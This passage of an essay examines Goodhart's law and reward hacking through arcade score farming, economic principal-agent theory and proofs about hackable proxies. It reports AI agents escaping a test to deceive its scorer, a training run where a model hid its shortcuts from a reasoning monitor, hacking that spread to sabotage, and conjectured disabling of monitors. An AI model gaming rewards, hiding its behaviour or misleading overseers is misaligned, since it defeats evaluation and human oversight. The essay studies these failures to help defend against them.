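| Regressional | The score differs from the goal, partly through luck, and picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest | The best of 27 equally good chatbots looks better than it is | Test the winner again |
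| Extremal | The score tracks the goal in the normal range but not at extremes | 90,000 points on Asteroids took skill, while 41 million also took 58 hours | Limit lives or time |
| Causal | The score and the goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other | Good players have long games, but a longer game doesn't make someone a good player | Stop rewarding length |
| Adversarial | Somebody games the score on purpose | AI agents break out of a test to deceive the scorer | Keep the scorer out of reach and check independently |

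*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as the easiest to beat, because ordinary statistics can correct for it. Its example is a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt, as Atari's engineers found.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left out adversarial overoptimisation because the models in its experiments weren't powerful enough for it. It warned that more powerful models could change this, and that its results might then no longer hold. Since the ExploitGym escape of July 2026, a lack of model power is no longer a valid reason to leave it out.

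How much harm a flawed score does depends on how large its errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the simple model

M = G + ξ

where *M* is the measured score, *G* is the real goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If ξ follows a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare, the law is weak. But if ξ follows a power law, under which huge errors turn up fairly often, and its tail is thicker than the goal's, the highest scores go with worse results. Among the top values of *M*, a higher score then means a lower *G* on average.

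Farming creates errors of this second kind. Most Asteroids players' scores were a rough guide to their skill, but a few lurkers' scores were off by millions. Caps work so well, even when the limit is arbitrary, because they remove these huge errors and hardly affect anyone else. A benchmark of pass-or-fail tasks has a built-in cap, because an exploit can gain at most one mark per task. But an exploit that works on every task can still raise the score to 100 percent.

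### Rewarding only what can be measured

Economists have studied the same problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered whether to pay teachers according to their students' test results. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on what the tests covered. (Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test, which is closer to fraud.)

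Their model of a building contractor shows how a bonus can leave a homeowner worse off than no bonus. The contractor divides time between finishing promptly, which the homeowner can measure, and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't. They assume that the contractor will happily work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how those hours are divided, and that a job done without attention to detail is worthless. At a fixed wage, the contractor divides the hours as the homeowner asks. With even a small bonus for speed, the contractor spends all the hours on speed, and the job is worthless. A fixed wage is therefore best, even though speed is easy to measure.

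The assumptions are strong, and a real contractor would probably keep some pride in the work. The economic model also doesn't transfer neatly to AI, because reinforcement learning needs some reward to learn from, and a fixed wage would teach the AI nothing. But Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies that transfer. An employer can restrict what workers do instead of paying them to behave, much as a benchmark keeper can block internet access. Or the employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could reward one agent for passing tests and have a second agent, whose reward doesn't depend on the tests, judge the quality of the code.

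Wang and Huang apply this theory to AI and argue that reward hacking is inevitable. They prove that an agent will put too little effort into qualities its evaluators don't measure, under assumptions they think no alignment researcher should deny. In the proof, a number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the real goal. Any value above zero produces some distortion, but the amount varies greatly.

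Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, but the evaluator measures only one and rewards it at its true value. Suppose also that the amount of each quality achieved is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split of effort maximises total value. In the model, an agent with λ = 0.5 splits its effort 80–20, which reduces total value by only 5 percent. With λ = 0.9, the split is 99–1 and the loss is about 23 percent. Developers may still be able to make the distortion small, even if a proof shows that some will always remain.

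### Why hardly any proxy is safe from hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* whether a careful designer could write a proxy that nobody can exploit. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true goal. A policy is a complete way of behaving, which may include random choices.

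They give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, which is worse for the owner. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot never gains reward by cleaning fewer rooms, though leaving the kitchen out of the reward may still leave the owner worse off.

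That proxy is safe only if the robot never chooses at random. Suppose it can toss a coin to decide whether to clean a room. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 2 to the owner. Always cleaning the attic, and cleaning the bedroom half the time, scores 1.5 on average but is worth only 1.5 to the owner, so the proxy gives the worse policy the higher score.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the agent can choose any policy, including randomised ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true goal does and useless ones that give every policy the same score. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. But for any finite set of policies that includes at least two really different ones, a useful unhackable proxy exists, even if it isn't a perfect copy of the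 goal.

The result assumes a world with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the two policies differ by a trivial amount, or if no training process would ever find the bad one. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe setting, and then testing the policy before using it.

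The practical lesson for record-keepers is to restrict what players may do rather than keep looking for a perfect scoring rule. Arcade communities did this when they limited visits to a doorway or banned pterodactyl hunting. Such rules still leave infinitely many strategies, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will work, and someone has to keep monitoring how people play.

### Removing a score and training against it

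When MARP zeroed the Rolling Crash score, the player still knew the trick and could use it elsewhere. A penalty in training changes the model itself, making the penalized behavior less likely. This is often better, but the penalty applies only to what the detector catches. If the detector catches 90 percent of open cheating and 10 percent of hidden cheating, a model can avoid most of the penalties by becoming honest or by hiding what it does, and training favors both changes.

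Google saw something like this in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). The model discussed shortcuts openly 61 percent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

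*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61 percent refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same amount, every 100 hacks at the start became 126, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone counting suspicious words would have thought the model was improving.

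This was one small run, not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. *CoT Monitoring* had found that using a reasoning monitor in training can produce better-behaved agents when the optimization is light. Developers who do this should keep a second monitor that plays no part in training, or they will have no way to tell whether the model has stopped hacking or only stopped mentioning it.

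A model that earns reward from an exploit in training also becomes more likely to use exploits elsewhere, whereas the old farmed Joust 2 scores that Twin Galaxies let stand did no further harm. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training a model on hacks that did minor harm raised its rate of successful hacking on tasks involving serious harm from 28 percent to 78 percent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably helped the hacking spread.

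*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarizes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to hack programming tasks also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. A later reproduction with openly available models reliably produced the hacking, but only sometimes the wider misbehavior. Three remedies worked for Anthropic: preventing the hacks, using more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", or telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed. Inoculation prompting resembles opening a separate track for milking, where players do the same thing without learning to think of it as breaking the rules.

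### How far the analogy goes

The best argument for learning from arcades is that their referees regularly judged players far better than themselves. Koziel didn't need to drive a 5.51-second Dragster race to show that the program doesn't allow one. Checking can be much easier than playing, and GPT-4o's success in monitoring a stronger model suggests that this also holds for some AI work. Keepers of AI benchmarks also have powers that arcade referees lacked, such as planting exploits and rerunning the same model on a repaired test. The low cheating rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models suggest that developers can respond when people measure the problem.

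One argument against relying on arcade practice is that it probably looks more successful than it was. We know about Rogers because he was caught, but nobody knows how many false scores are still on the boards. Even the famous successes were slow. The Dragster record stood for about 35 years, though it did little harm beyond depriving other players of a title. If an AI agent deletes another team's files or breaks into a company, the damage is done before any referee reads the transcript, and removing the agent's score afterwards doesn't repair it.

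Arcade players also rarely controlled the referee. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will go from gaming an evaluation to actively degrading it. Their formal analysis is only partial, but the ExploitGym agents had already shown some interest in the scorer. A stronger agent might disable a monitor or mislead the people reading its reports, which would make *q* depend partly on the agent, contrary to the deterrence model's assumption.

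The analogy therefore works best for published benchmark results, where the benchmark's keeper can delay the ranking, rerun the released model and hold a named company responsible. It works much less well for agents already doing real work, which have to be stopped in time, and for training, where the grader's decisions shape the next model.
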